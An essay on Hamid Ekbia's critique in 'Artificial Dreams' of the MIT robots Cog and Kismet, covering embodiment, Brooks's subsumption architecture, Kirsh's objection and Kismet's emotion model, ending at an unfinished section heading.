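# Hamid Ekbia on Cog, Kismet and artificial emotion

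## Ekbia's book and the two robots it examines

Rodney Brooks, Cynthia Breazeal and their colleagues built the robots Cog and Kismet at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1990s. Cog had a head, a torso and two arms. Kismet was only a head, with a face that could smile and frown. The group assumed that a machine would need a body and people to learn from before it could have anything like human intelligence. Hamid Ekbia's *Artificial Dreams* (2008), a critical history of artificial intelligence (AI), examines the two robots as one of several cases. The dispute between Ekbia and the roboticists concerns emotion, sociality and embodiment, the thesis that having a body of a certain kind shapes intelligence or is a condition of it.

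Ekbia began as an electrical engineer, with degrees from the Abadan Institute of Technology in Iran and the University of California, Los Angeles. He then took a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science at Indiana University, where he was taught by Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In the preface to *Artificial Dreams*, Ekbia recalls a friend giving him a copy of Hofstadter's book in the 1980s, and thanks Hofstadter for teaching him skepticism toward unfounded claims. He was an associate professor at Indiana when *Artificial Dreams* came out. He joined Syracuse University as a University Professor in January 2023, and Syracuse University Today (2022) announced that he would also direct its Autonomous Systems Policy Institute. His later writing includes *Heteronomous Humans and Autonomous Agents* (2015), a paper on "relational" intelligence.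 A speaker biography, *Dr. Hamid Ekbia*, lists a forthcoming book on AI called *Let Us Calculate*.

### The plan of the book

Each of the nine chapters of *Artificial Dreams* pairs an approach to AI with a program, a machine or a family of them. Ekbia starts with the General Problem Solver, a program from the field's first years, and moves on to others including Deep Blue (IBM's chess computer), Cyc (a vast hand-built store of common-sense knowledge) and neural networks. Chapter 8 covers Cog, whose approach Ekbia calls neorobotics, which means building robots whose intelligence is supposed to arise from physical interaction with the world. Chapter 9 covers Copycat, an analogy-making program from the research group of Hofstadter, Ekbia's teacher. Ekbia is therefore assessing his teacher's work alongside that of his teacher's rivals. He is open about his debt to Hofstadter, but it is still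 relevant when weighing his judgments.

Ekbia wanted the chapters to help explain why AI researchers so often announce revolutions. In his account, the founders of a new approach declare that intelligence is nothing but X, or that it has nothing to do with Y. The symbolic school, which dominated the early decades, held that intelligence was nothing but the manipulation of tokens and had nothing to do with the body or its environment. The neoroboticists answered that intelligence was nothing but physical interaction and had nothing to do with representation, or internal models of the world. Ekbia thinks that none of these dichotomies can be maintained in practice, and that each revolution ends up as a limited reform that the mainstream absorbs.

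Ekbia's pattern has held up unevenly as history, since connectionism, the neural-network approach he covers in chapter 6, later became mainstream. For Cog and Kismet, though, it implies something specific that a reader can check, namely that Brooks's break with older AI should turn out smaller than it first looked.

Ekbia calls his method technical-critical practice. He takes it from Philip Agre, an AI researcher turned critic of the field's assumptions, who called it "critical technical practice". The critic has to examine a system's formal and technical details as well as the ideas its builders took for granted. Ekbia insisted on both because he found that scholars in science studies, the sociological and historical study of how scientists work, were sometimes too removed from the technical details, though he borrowed a good deal from them. He also noticed that AI researchers had met their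 philosophical critics with incomprehension or outrage and had mostly disregarded the sociological ones.

In the *Epilogue*, Ekbia also complains that scientists in general review and replicate each other's work but rarely examine the background assumptions that guide it, leaving that to philosophers, sociologists and other outsiders. He set out to examine such assumptions from within, to contribute to AI rather than refute it.

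### Building, explaining and talking

According to Ekbia's prologue, people in AI do three things at once. As engineers, they build working systems. As scientists, they try to explain the human mind and human behavior. They also describe what their machines do in psychological terms, a habit Ekbia calls the discursive practice.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, considered it both engineering and science and saw no conflict between the two. Ekbia disagrees because they have different tests of success. An engineer succeeds when the system performs as specified, but a theory of human behavior has to account for people who seek truth, follow rules and pursue goals, and a program can perform well without explaining any of that. Researchers use psychological vocabulary to bridge the gap between what they have built and what they would like to have explained.

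The habit of describing machines in mental terms is older than electronic computers. Ekbia quotes Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines, admitting in 1838 that the analogy with operations of the mind had "almost forced" such words upon him, and that he found them convenient and meant to keep them. AI researchers also describe people in engineering terms. Ekbia accepts analogy as such and, following Hofstadter, even allows that it may be the core of human thought. He objects, as Agre does, that researchers apply words for minds to machines without attending to how vague the words become.

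Ekbia goes further and says that the discursive practice widens the gap it should bridge. He mentions in passing a program that supposedly explains why a shuttle launch failed. Someone who hears of such a program pictures the launch pad, the rocket and the engineers, and assumes that the program contains something roughly comparable, though it may not. To take an invented example, the program might contain a few dozen symbols with names like LAUNCH, ENGINE and COLD, and some rules for linking them. If the programmer replaced every name with a random string of letters, the program would run exactly as before, but nobody reading the chain of symbols it produced would guess that it had anything to do with a shuttle.

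The program works by matching and linking symbols, but its builders also offer it as a scientific model of how people explain events. The word "explains" makes the engineering and the science look like a single achievement, which removes the pressure to ask what is missing. The builders of the next program can then adopt the same vocabulary as though it had already been justified, and add another layer. Ekbia uses the term "Attribution Fallacy" for readers' uncritical acceptance that a program is dealing with the real situation. He mostly blames researchers, few of whom warn their readers how tiny the world inside the program is. But he grants that they are human and partly fall for the effect themselves, and that the field's scientific and engineering ambitions pull them in opposite directions.

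It seems fairly clear that flattering words can hide a gap. Ekbia's claim that they also widen it is harder to support, because it depends on what researchers do next, and he mostly asserts it in the prologue. The support has to come from the histories of particular systems, which is one reason Cog and Kismet matter to his argument.

### Ekbia's standard, and what he means by a dream

Ekbia accepts bugs and breakdowns as part of technical work, citing a Persian adage to the effect that nobody gets into the water with dry feet. He looks at how the builders respond. In his view, the builders of a good project trace a fault back to the assumption that produced it, instead of finding a quick fix and leaving the assumption alone. They begin with a small domain that they understand well rather than leaping from a raw intuition to a complicated system, and they keep to their stated design principles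 as the project grows instead of quietly dropping them.

Ekbia's overall standard is how well the builders' claims about a system match what it does and what it signifies. "Signifies" is a loose word, but it most naturally means whatever the system's performance shows about minds, beyond the fact that the machine works. By this standard, a system with seemingly trivial ambitions can be more promising than a grand project whose builders claim more than they have achieved.

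The standard measures candor more than achievement. A pocket calculator whose makers claim only that it does sums would meet it perfectly, but no one would learn anything about thinking from it. Ekbia says that he sometimes picked old or minor systems, ones that even their makers might think insignificant, because inferior systems show most plainly how readily people over-interpret a machine. That makes sense for studying over-interpretation, but such systems are a poor sample of what AI could do. This is less of a problem for Cog, the most ambitious robot its laboratory had built.

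Ekbia uses "dream" in the book's title to mean something that motivates inquiry, drives action and invites commitment, and he explicitly rejects the reading that AI is a delusion. He places AI in a long line of human attempts to make things in the human image, and he expects the dream to last whether or not the field succeeds. The chapter on Cog is subtitled "La Mettrie's Mechanical Dream", after the eighteenth-century French physician who wrote that man is a machine. Given what Ekbia means by the word, calling Cog a dream does not by itself count against it. The book's stated goal is to separate the dreams that researchers have realized, or could realize, from those that exist only in the way people talk.

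On the opening page of the chapter on Cog, Ekbia briefly applies the standard to four of the designers' own words, explaining each in brackets. Cog is "embodied" in that it has a body like a human one, "or some fraction thereof", and "embedded" in that it is socialized, though "in a very minor way". It is also "developing", and it is "integrated" in that it is meant to combine data from the equivalents of several sense organs. Ekbia uses the brackets to criticize the designers' vocabulary by showing how modest the facts behind it are. He then quotes Brooks's prediction that the distinction between people and robots will disappear.

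Review extracts on Cambridge University Press's page for *Artificial Dreams* suggest that the book was well received, though publishers choose favourable extracts. Charles Tappert of Pace University, writing in *CHOICE*, a review magazine for academic libraries, marked it "Highly Recommended" and considered its taxonomy and historical review of the different views of AI a major contribution. Michael Palij's *Do AI researchers dream of electric sheep?* (2009), in the psychology review journal *PsycCRITIQUES*, described it as part history and part critical analysis. Palij praised its clear style and broad coverage, and recommended it especially to cognitive psychologists who had lost touch with AI. Both extracts praise the book's survey of AI, but neither assesses its argument about the discursive practice or mentions the robots. Ekbia's website, For a Better Future, describes the book as still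 relevant a decade after publication.

### Cog and Kismet

*Humanoid Robots*, by Adams, Breazeal and colleagues, dates the start of the project to 1993. Brooks led it, and his early collaborators included Lynn Stein, an assistant professor, and the graduate student Cynthia Ferrell, who later published as Cynthia Breazeal. In June 1994, MIT News' *Can a robot teach us how people learn?* (1994) described a torso with two arms, two hands, and a neck and hips that each moved in three ways. Brooks said in the same article that he would know the team had succeeded when the graduate students felt bad about switching the robot off, a test that measures the students' reactions rather than the machine itself.

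Cog was about the size of a man from the waist up and had no legs. Its later form had twenty-one degrees of freedom, or independent directions of movement. MIT News' *Team building humanoid robot* reported that Brooks's ultimate goal was to build Commander Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, though he admitted that this would probably not happen in his lifetime.

The team changed as graduate students came and went. The laboratory's page *People Working on Cog* describes Aaron Edsinger and Una-May O'Reilly as designing a face for the robot, and Bryan Adams as giving it a framework modeled on human energy metabolism. Adams hoped this would lay a foundation for "human experiences" that robots lacked, such as tiredness and soreness. The step from a model of energy use to an experience of soreness is a fair example of what Ekbia means by the discursive practice. The group had stopped developing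 Cog by 2003, so the project's results were already known when Ekbia wrote about it.

Breazeal's team began work on Kismet in 1997. Discover's *The Robot That Loves People* describes a human-sized aluminum head with red rubber lips, fuzzy eyebrows, curly pink ears and huge baby-doll eyes. The robot had no limbs and was fixed to a workbench. It had cameras behind the pupils and in the middle of the face, and fifteen motorized movements worked the ears, brows, eyelids, lips and jaw, according to MIT CSAIL's *The Hardware Design*. A speech synthesizer gave it a young child's voice. About fifteen computers behind a wall ran the robot.

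Ekbia introduces Kismet in half a sentence, under the heading "developing", as a "baby" version of Cog that is meant to go through development. MIT's own pages only partly support this description. *MIT team building social robot*, from MIT News, describes Kismet as Breazeal's project, with its own team, and Cog as "another robot" in the same laboratory, closely related to Kismet. The MIT AI Lab's *Humanoid Robotics Group* page also presents the two as separate machines. Kismet came four years after Cog and was never going to develop into it, though the two shared some vision software.

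The word "baby" fits Kismet's design. Breazeal wanted people to treat the robot as caregivers treat an infant, and she modeled its features on those that bring out a nurturing response in adults. Kismet also grew out of the work on Cog. Brooks told the writer Erik Davis, for Feed's *Ecce Robo* (2000), that the team gave no thought to human development when they first trained Cog, but then found that its learning problems were easier to solve in stages, much as a baby develops, than with everything switched on at once. That finding, together with a filmed session in which Cog and Breazeal seemed to take turns with a block, led the group toward a social robot.

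So the staged learning began on Cog itself, which was in a sense the infant from the start. On *Joanna's Cog Page*, Joanna Bryson (1995) gave the team's aim as something approaching human intelligence, "at least of a six-month old child". Ekbia condensed too much in his remark. This does little harm to his general argument, but it blurs which robot the designers' claims were about, and the claims differ. Brooks used Cog mainly to test what a body contributes to intelligence, whereas Breazeal built Kismet to draw people into a relationship through its face and voice.

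## Whether intelligence needs a body: Brooks's robots and Cog

The idea that intelligence needs a body covers three separate claims:

- A body of some kind is necessary for intelligence.
- A humanlike body is necessary for humanlike intelligence.
- A machine that can sense and act on its surroundings does not need internal representations of them.

A person can accept one of these three claims and reject another, though Brooks and his group defended some version of all three, often with the same robots as evidence. *Embodied AI as Science* notes that much research with robots fits robotic functionalism, the view that the body connects a machine's internal representations to the things they stand for, while thinking still consists of manipulating those representations. A robotic functionalist therefore thinks that bodies matter but does not object to representation.

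### Brooks's reasons for wanting a body

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, gives two reasons why a body matters. The first is that a physical robot exposes its builder's wrong assumptions. A researcher working in simulation can assume that the simulated camera is realistic or that small errors of movement will not matter, but a real robot will drive into the wall if those assumptions are wrong. Brooks concedes in a footnote that a builder can still cheat by simplifying the room. He found that the puzzles AI researchers had worked on seldom came up for real robots, while perception and movement, which had looked easy, became major problems. The second reason is that physical contact with the world gives a machine's symbols their meaning. If a program explains each symbol only through other symbols, the chain of explanations never ends. Brooks thinks only physical contact can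 end it, and writes that without it "Everything is random symbols."

Only the argument about meaning would show that a body is necessary, if it works. The argument about honesty is good advice for people who build robots, but it has little bearing on a machine that doesn't need to move around. Brooks is also less sure that a body is necessary than his remark on random symbols suggests. Elsewhere in the same paper, he says that human organization is clearly sufficient for intelligence, but that nobody knows whether it is necessary and neither side of the dispute should assume that it is.

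Brooks also argues from evolution. Perception and movement took far longer to evolve than reasoning did, and he infers that reasoning must be built on them. Animals may well have come to reason that way, but it does not follow that engineers must build intelligent machines in the same order.

The case for a humanlike body came with Cog. According to MIT News in 1998, the theory behind the robot was that people and robots need the human form to shape human thoughts. Vernon, Metta and Sandini (2007), who worked on a later humanoid robot called iCub, argue that what a system understands depends on what it can do and what it has done, so it needs a body compatible with ours to understand the world in a way compatible with ours.

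It is unclear how much of the human body this requires. Cog had no legs, and Cog Shop's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page by the group that ran the robot, explained that research on how people and robots interact did not need them. Matthew Williamson, a graduate student on the team, added that infants do many interesting things long before they walk. Both are sensible reasons for not building legs. But if the form of the body shapes thought, leaving out the lower half should matter at some point, and the team had no account of when.

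### One robot in three layers

Earlier mobile robots mostly worked in a fixed sequence. Shakey, developed at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, planned a path through the model and then moved. Brooks complains that such robots were extremely slow, even though they ran on the most powerful computers available and worked in specially simplified rooms. Perception and model-building took up much of the computing time.

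Brooks instead builds robots from simple behaviors that link sensing directly to action, without a central world model. This approach is called behavior-based robotics, and he combines the behaviors using a scheme called the subsumption architecture.

Suppose a builder has a wheeled robot with a ring of sonar sensors, which measure distance by echo, similar to Allen, the first robot Brooks programmed in layers. The builder starts with a layer that only avoids obstacles. It steers the wheels away from anything close on one side and stops them if something is directly ahead. With this layer alone, the robot stands still in an empty room and retreats when someone walks up to it. The builder tests the layer until it works reliably and then makes no further changes to it.

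Next the builder adds a wandering layer, which picks a random heading every few seconds. If that heading went directly to the wheels, the robot would soon hit a wall, so the wandering layer also reads the avoidance layer's signal and combines the two. If the heading is straight ahead and a chair is slightly to the left, the combined command is a gentle right turn. The wandering layer puts this command on the wire to the wheels in place of the avoidance layer's steering command. The architecture is named for this override, in which the higher layer subsumes the lower one. The avoidance layer keeps running, and its emergency stop still works.

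Finally, the builder adds an exploring layer, which selects a distant open spot and sends a heading toward it. This heading replaces the random heading inside the wandering layer. When the exploring layer stops sending, the random headings take over again. If a person steps into the robot's path, the avoidance signal pushes the robot aside while the exploring layer keeps sending its heading, so the robot curves around the person and carries on without making a new plan. If the exploring layer breaks down, the robot still wanders about without hitting things.

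All the layers run at once. They exchange only small numbers, typically of 8 or 16 bits, whose meaning depends entirely on what the sending and receiving circuits do with them. A higher layer connects to the wiring inside a lower one, so a builder who changes the lower layer may have to rework everything above it.

Another of the laboratory's robots, Herbert, took the idea further. It collected soda cans and kept no information for longer than three seconds. Its laser system drove it up to a can, and the arm's circuits started the arm when they detected that the wheels had stopped, without any message from the laser system that a can was there. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. Brooks reports more than a hundred successful pickups and many hours of navigation, but only "one finale" in which the robot did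 the whole job, so the evidence for the complete task is thin. He also remarks that observers easily credited Herbert with planning paths and building maps, neither of which it did, a point very close to Ekbia's own warning about AI.

### What Cog could do

With Cog, the group moved from insect-like robots to a humanlike one. The main evidence that this might work came from the earlier robots, one of which had learned to walk on six legs. Pattie Maes and Brooks gave each leg its own behaviors, which kept track of what the other legs were doing, and a switch on the belly supplied negative feedback. According to Brooks, the legs flailed at first. After about twenty trials per leg, over a minute or two, the robot reliably walked with the alternating three-legged gait that insects use.

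Cog's body was much more elaborate. Scassellati (1999), in *Imitation and Mechanisms of Joint Attention*, describes two cameras in each eye, one covering about 110 degrees and the other about 20 degrees at the same resolution. This roughly imitates human sight, which is sharp in the center and blurry at the edges. The neck moved in three ways and each arm in six. The arms had springs that let them yield when they hit something, whereas an ordinary industrial arm would keep pushing.

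Williamson, who built the arms, compared the idea to putting a container of milk back in the fridge. A person lets the arm swing like a pendulum rather than steering it through every point. This seems to be the project's best argument for embodiment, because the arm's mechanics guide movement that a control program would otherwise have to direct.

By 1998 Cog could reach for a target that it saw, and could nod or shake its head in imitation of a researcher. For reaching, the program only had to convert two numbers for the direction of the eyes and head into two numbers for the arm's position. Cog learned such skills by trial and error. When the team replaced its head with one that had completely different mechanics, they ran the same software again and the robot relearned how to flick its eyes to a target. The robot had to learn about its own body through experience, which supports the theory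 of embodiment, but the same learning program worked with either head, which counts against it.

To make eye contact, Cog first had to find a face, and Scassellati judged existing methods too slow for a robot that had to respond to live people. His system used the wide-angle cameras to pick out places where something had moved or where it had found a face before. It compared those places with a template of the light and dark regions of a face and turned the eyes to the best match so that the narrow-angle cameras could examine it in detail. The early filtering ruled out most of the image, so the system could search for faces twenty times a second with little loss of accuracy.

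This was useful engineering, but it was far from being evidence about human thought, and the team did not claim otherwise. Cog Shop told visitors that the robot could not recall what it had done two minutes earlier because it had no long-term memory, which none of the research had required.

Cog also departed from rules Brooks set in 1991, that his robots should move around and carry all their computers on board. Cog stayed in one place, and most of its computers were outside its body. Ekbia expects builders to keep to their design principles, so this counts against the project a little, though Brooks had called the rule about onboard computers perhaps arbitrary.

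### "Nothing but" physical interaction

Ekbia opens his chapter on Cog by contrasting the robot with classical AI. Borrowing a description from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, he says classical AI treats cognition as abstract (the body is irrelevant), individual (a solitary mind does the thinking), rational (reasoning is the model case of intelligence) and detached (thinking is separate from perception and action). Cog's designers described it as embodied, embedded, developing and integrated.

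Most of these terms are rough opposites, such as "embodied" and "abstract" or "embedded" and "individual". But "developing" is not really the opposite of "rational", since children develop into people who reason. Ekbia writes that Cog only "seemingly" departs from all earlier AI.

Ekbia gives the grounds for that doubt in the book's prologue, where he argues that neorobotics reduced intelligence to physical interaction and denied that it had anything to do with representation. He compares AI's revolutions to the violence of European anarchists around 1900, which shocked everyone but changed little, and notes that most anarchists ended up in one of the older political camps.

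Brooks's own texts support about half of the charge. He says that he has advocated robots with no reasoning systems, no symbols and no representations that a program can manipulate. But he calls it "invalid" to read him as rejecting representation altogether, and says that his robots can have partial models of the world suited to particular tasks. He gives the example of Toto, a robot by Maja Mataric that built a map of landmarks as it wandered around an office. Each landmark had its own small circuit. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer activated the circuit for that place, and the activation spread from neighbor to neighbor until it reached the circuit for Toto's current position, along with a recommendation of which way to go. Brooks also lists representations, plans and goals in *New Approaches to Robotics* among the things that the new approach had demonstrated. So "nothing to do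 with representation" misdescribes his position, though the misunderstanding was predictable, since he had called an earlier paper *Intelligence without Representation*.

Some readers suggested that Brooks was exaggerating for effect and privately knew that robots would need a mixture of old and new methods. Brooks denied it. He thought that his approach could "cover the whole story", including human intelligence, and that thought and consciousness would emerge without anyone programming them. He also rejected the compromise of putting a symbolic reasoner on top of reactive layers, because he thought it only postponed the reasoner's problems.

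The group's position had broadened by the time of Cog. *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) proposed four essences of intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the formula that intelligence is "nothing but" one thing. The formula therefore fits Brooks's position in 1991 better than it fits Cog, the robot in Ekbia's chapter. But the broadening supports Ekbia's prediction that the break with older AI would prove smaller than it first looked.

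### Kirsh's objection

*Intelligence without Representation* appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991, and the same volume carried a reply by David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, takes Brooks to be claiming that about 97 percent of human activity runs without concepts, on the kind of control that people share with insects. Kirsh prefers to argue about concepts because "representation" is too vague. If a signal represents whatever it reliably varies with, Brooks's robots have many representations. Having a concept requires more, since an agent with the concept "red" grasps that apples and paint can both be red, and can consider whether some other thing might be red too.

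Kirsh concedes that a person doing a jigsaw puzzle can rely mostly on looking, because the shapes show which piece fits and placing a correct piece never spoils a later move. He thinks finding out how far such methods go can only do good.

He objects that they work only where the surroundings contain enough cues and mistakes do no lasting harm. People often have to deal with things they cannot see, including what other people will do next. Even making tea requires working out how many cups the guests will need and whether a loaded tray can be carried safely to the parlor. Learning is another difficulty, because a robot that finds soda cans by looking for a red streak cannot use that cue to recognize a coffee cup. A household robot that makes a midnight snack would also have to weigh hunger against taste and diet, whereas the robots of the time acted on whichever drive was strongest. This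 example applies directly to Cog, which Ekbia describes as meant to become the dream household robot.

Kirsh also disputes that reasoning with concepts is too slow for ordinary life. A speaker chooses among dozens of words within a fraction of a second, and that choice must involve concepts of some sort.

Brooks writes in *Intelligence Without Reason* that nobody could yet say his approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems, but that nobody could say so of symbolic AI either. He points to the trend in his own robots, from the first, which had two motors and a handful of sonar sensors, to the newest, which had 23 motors and more than 150 sensors.

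This is a fair answer to someone who doubts that the method can handle complicated machines, but it does not address Kirsh's worry about concepts. Toto comes closer, since it could head for places it could not currently sense. But it could use its map only to get around. Its design gave it no way to tell another robot the route or consider what would happen if someone locked a door. On the evidence of 1991, Kirsh had the stronger argument, and Cog's nodding and reaching did not change that.

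### The three claims in 2026

AI models such as Anthropic's Claude now prove difficult theorems. They can write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the proofs can be verified without relying on anyone's impression of the machine. Claude has no body, so intelligence, on any ordinary understanding of it, does not require one.

A defender of Brooks could reply in two ways. The first is that Brooks took intelligence to be the sort of thing humans do nearly all the time, and hardly anyone spends the day proving theorems. That is true, but it turns a claim about intelligence into a claim about everyday activity. The second is that Claude's contact with the world comes from the people who wrote its training text, all of whom had bodies. This may well be right, and it would save part of Brooks's argument about meaning, but the defender would still be conceding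 that the machine itself can do without a body.

Brooks recounts that Alan Turing considered building a machine with cameras, microphones and a way to move around, but decided in 1948 that games and codebreaking were better places to start because they need little contact with the outside world. Mathematics also needs little such contact.

Situatedness, the thesis that intelligent action depends on its surroundings, holds up better here than embodiment. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and proposed software environments such as operating systems and databases instead. A program can act in such an environment and get feedback without having a body. A proof checker can serve as this kind of environment for a system that writes proofs, since it rejects faulty steps however plausible they look.

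The general claim that machines do not need internal representations also looks weak. It is hard to see how a system could prove a deep theorem without something that functions as concepts do in Kirsh's sense. But this does not vindicate the hand-built symbolic models that Brooks attacked, because a neural network like Claude learns whatever internal structure it has. Kirsh allowed for this possibility, writing that a system might have the abilities that go with concepts without passing symbols around internally. Brooks's narrower point, that a robot can avoid furniture or pick up a can without consulting a central model, still holds.

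Machines' success in mathematics does not test the claim that humanlike understanding requires a humanlike body, because nobody had suggested that proving theorems requires one. Progress in robotics has not settled the claim either, and people still dispute how close robots are to human dexterity. A robot with excellent hands would show only that such a body is possible. To show that it is necessary, researchers would have to compare machines with and without humanlike bodies and find that those without them failed to understand things that people learn through their bodies.

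## Kismet's emotions and the Attribution Fallacy

A robot's body also gives people something to react to. Kismet's face could look frightened, pleased or sad, and Breazeal (2003), in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, uses the same words for the states of the program behind it. Ekbia's warnings about how AI researchers talk apply directly here. The words are literally true only if Kismet had feelings, and if they are just labels, they can mislead people into thinking it did.

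### What the machine evokes and what people conclude

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s. The program imitated a psychotherapist by swapping a few words in whatever a person typed and returning the result as a question. Brooks (2002) recounts in *Flesh and Machines* that some people confided in it for hours. The Eliza effect, people's readiness to read far more understanding into a computer's output than is there, is named after the program.

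Ekbia thinks that many things besides text can have this effect, including a computer-generated painting, a computer-composed mazurka in the style of Chopin and an "eyeball-to-eyeball encounter". He calls the broader phenomenon the Generalized Eliza Effect and associates it with the power of AI artifacts to delude a casual observer. The flip side, he says, is the Attribution Fallacy, in which the observer uncritically accepts that the program is dealing with the real situation.

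The effect is an impression, and the fallacy is a conclusion someone draws from it. A visitor who sees Kismet shrink back and feels a pang of sympathy has experienced the effect. She commits the fallacy only if she accepts, without looking further, that the robot was frightened. Ekbia blurs this distinction a little, since "delude" implies a false belief, but it is worth keeping because people who know exactly how Kismet works still react to the robot.

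Kismet also shows why Ekbia needs the broader term. In the invented shuttle program described earlier, a programmer could remove the misleading impression by replacing every name with random letters. If someone renamed Kismet's fear process G47, its eyes would still widen and visitors would still see fear. Careful wording in a research paper can't remove that impression, because it comes from the robot's face.

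### How a face that comes too close produces a look of fear

Kismet had three "drives", each a number that drifted upward unless something brought it back down. People satisfied the social drive, toys the stimulation drive and rest the fatigue drive. Each drive had a target range in the middle. With nobody around, the social drive rose toward an extreme that Breazeal labels "lonely", while a person who moved too much or came too close pushed it toward the opposite extreme, "overwhelmed".

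Nine emotion processes worked on a faster timescale: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sorrow, surprise, interest, boredom and calm. Suppose a visitor leans in quickly until her face nearly fills the robot's view. The vision system registers something big, close and fast, which triggers a "releaser", a small program that detects one kind of situation, in this case a threat.

Kismet's software then assigns three numbers to the threat, each between −1,250 and 1,250. Arousal measures how stimulating the event is, valence measures how good or bad it is, and stance measures whether the robot should approach or withdraw. For a threatening stimulus, Breazeal gives an arousal of 1,200, a valence of −1,000 and a stance of −1,000. The designers chose such values by hand.

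Each emotion process has a filter that lets through only the values that suit it. All three of the threat's numbers suit fear. Sorrow accepts the negative valence and the withdrawing stance but not the high arousal, and a process that lacks any of the three scores zero. The strength of each process is

A = E + B + P − δ

where E is the strength of the input that got through the filter and B is a constant that makes the emotion easier to trigger. P is a bonus for an emotion that is already active, which keeps the robot from switching rapidly between emotions, and δ is a decay term that makes the emotion fade within seconds. The strongest process wins outright.

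Breazeal added the filters because an earlier version, which averaged all the inputs, worked badly. Suppose the robot's fatigue contributes an arousal of −1,000 (an invented figure). Averaging this with the threat's 1,200 gives 100, which is close to neutral, so a tired robot would hardly react to a toy shaken in its face.

The winning numbers also set the face, by blending stored positions of its motors. For arousal, the blend is

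αP<sub>high</sub> + (1 − α)P<sub>low</sub>

where P<sub>high</sub> is a surprised face, P<sub>low</sub> is a tired one and α runs from 0 to 1. If α rises evenly with arousal, a value of 1,200 makes it 0.98, so this part of the blend is almost entirely the surprised face. Valence and stance add their own blends, and a special fear posture adds a grimace. Fear needs less strength to change the face than to trigger an escape, so the visitor sees the expression first and has a chance to back off. If she stays, the robot closes its eyes and turns its head away.

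The stance dimension illustrates the gap Ekbia sees between engineering and science. One psychological scheme arranges emotions by arousal and pleasure alone, which puts fear and anger close together. Breazeal added stance mainly to stop the robot from producing one when it should produce the other. She notes that some psychologists had proposed a similar third dimension, but her reason was practical, and its success on Kismet is little evidence of how fear and anger differ in people.

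People could read Kismet's expressions fairly well. Breazeal showed pictures of seven expressions to seventeen people, twelve of them children, and asked them to choose from ten labels. Their rate of picking the intended label ranged from 47 percent for fear to 83 percent for sorrow. Guessing would have given 10 percent. But the labels were all words such as "joy", "bored" and "stern", so the test could show which emotion a face resembled, but not whether anyone thought Kismet had emotions.

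### Telling praise from scolding

Kismet also responded to tone of voice. *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech* (Breazeal and Aryananda, 2002) describes a recognizer that ignored words. Its design relied on the psychologist Anne Fernald's work on how mothers speak to babies. Praise tends to rise and fall in an exaggerated curve, while scolding is low, loud and clipped.

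They trained the recognizer to sort utterances into praise, scolding, bids for attention, soothing and neutral speech, using 726 examples from two women who often worked with Kismet. It chose the right category for 82 percent of 371 new utterances by the same women. It correctly identified 78 of 80 scoldings and 64 of 84 instances of praise.

The harder test involved five women aged 23 to 54, who between them spoke English, Russian, French, German and Indonesian. Breazeal and Aryananda asked them to praise, scold and soothe the robot and to get its attention, and to signal when they thought they had communicated their intent. An observer later labeled 266 recorded utterances by intent and how strongly each one came across.

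| Strength of the utterance | Praise recognized | Scolding recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 14 of 18 | 20 of 23 |
| Medium | 8 of 20 | 12 of 36 |
| Weak | 1 of 14 | 6 of 20 |

The recognizer never mistook praise for scolding or scolding for praise. But it recognized only 61 of these 131 utterances, and usually mistook the rest for neutral speech or bids for attention. This was partly because women calling "Kismet" to get the robot's attention often used the rising and falling tune of praise. So the robot could tell praise from scolding when people exaggerated their tone, as many do with a baby, but often missed both when they didn't.

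Five speakers is a small sample. Breazeal and Aryananda also present the results as coming from naive speakers, although Breazeal mentions in a later paper that one of the five had interacted with Kismet frequently.

The women repeated themselves until the robot's face changed, and several felt "terrible" or "guilty" when a scolding succeeded. One, who regularly cared for the robot, told it, "Sorry, are you okay now? It's just an experiment, Kismet."

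### The argument against reading emotion into the response

Ekbia's prologue is about AI programs in general. The following argument about Kismet is a reconstruction from it:

1. Kismet's designers described the robot's states in words for human emotions.
2. People who met Kismet responded to it much as they would to a living creature.
3. The states that the words named were settings of a few control variables.
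4. People would have responded in the same way whether or not there was anything richer behind the face.
5. Their response is therefore no evidence that Kismet had emotions.

Breazeal was more careful than Ekbia's complaint about missing disclaimers suggests. She explains that "emotion" in quotation marks is an analogy with animals and humans, but she doesn't use the quotation marks consistently. She writes that a person shaking a toy too near the robot's face learns that she is "frightening" it, then writes in the next sentence, without quotation marks, that the person understands why the robot is frightened. She also says that a scolded Kismet evoked a "strong and similar" emotional response in the woman scolding it. The woman felt guilt, while Kismet had a low arousal value and a negative valence, and nothing in the experiment shows that the two were similar.

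"A few control variables" may slightly understate the system. According to Brooks, a high loneliness level made Kismet's vision system favor skin colors over the bright colors of toys, and made the robot more likely to show fear or anger at small annoyances. The emotion words therefore named something that affected the robot's behavior. Still, people had written the whole system, and Breazeal could fit the entire fear response into one diagram.

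The argument depends most on the claim that people would have responded in the same way regardless, and Brooks supplies some of the best evidence for it. His company iRobot developed a doll called My Real Baby, whose emotions its makers regarded as "certainly fake". Jim Lynch, who had designed the doll's electronics, had a prototype on his desk that one day asked for its bottle and then began to cry. Instead of switching it off, Lynch went around the office looking for a bottle, and was hurrying back with one when he realized what he was doing. If a doll can get this response from a man who knows its circuits, the same response to Kismet doesn't show whether Kismet is different from the doll.

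This conclusion leaves open whether Kismet had emotions. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence that a room is at 20 degrees, but the room may still be at that temperature. To show that Kismet had no emotions, a critic would also need an account of what emotions require and a reason to think Kismet lacked it.

### Turkle's quotation marks

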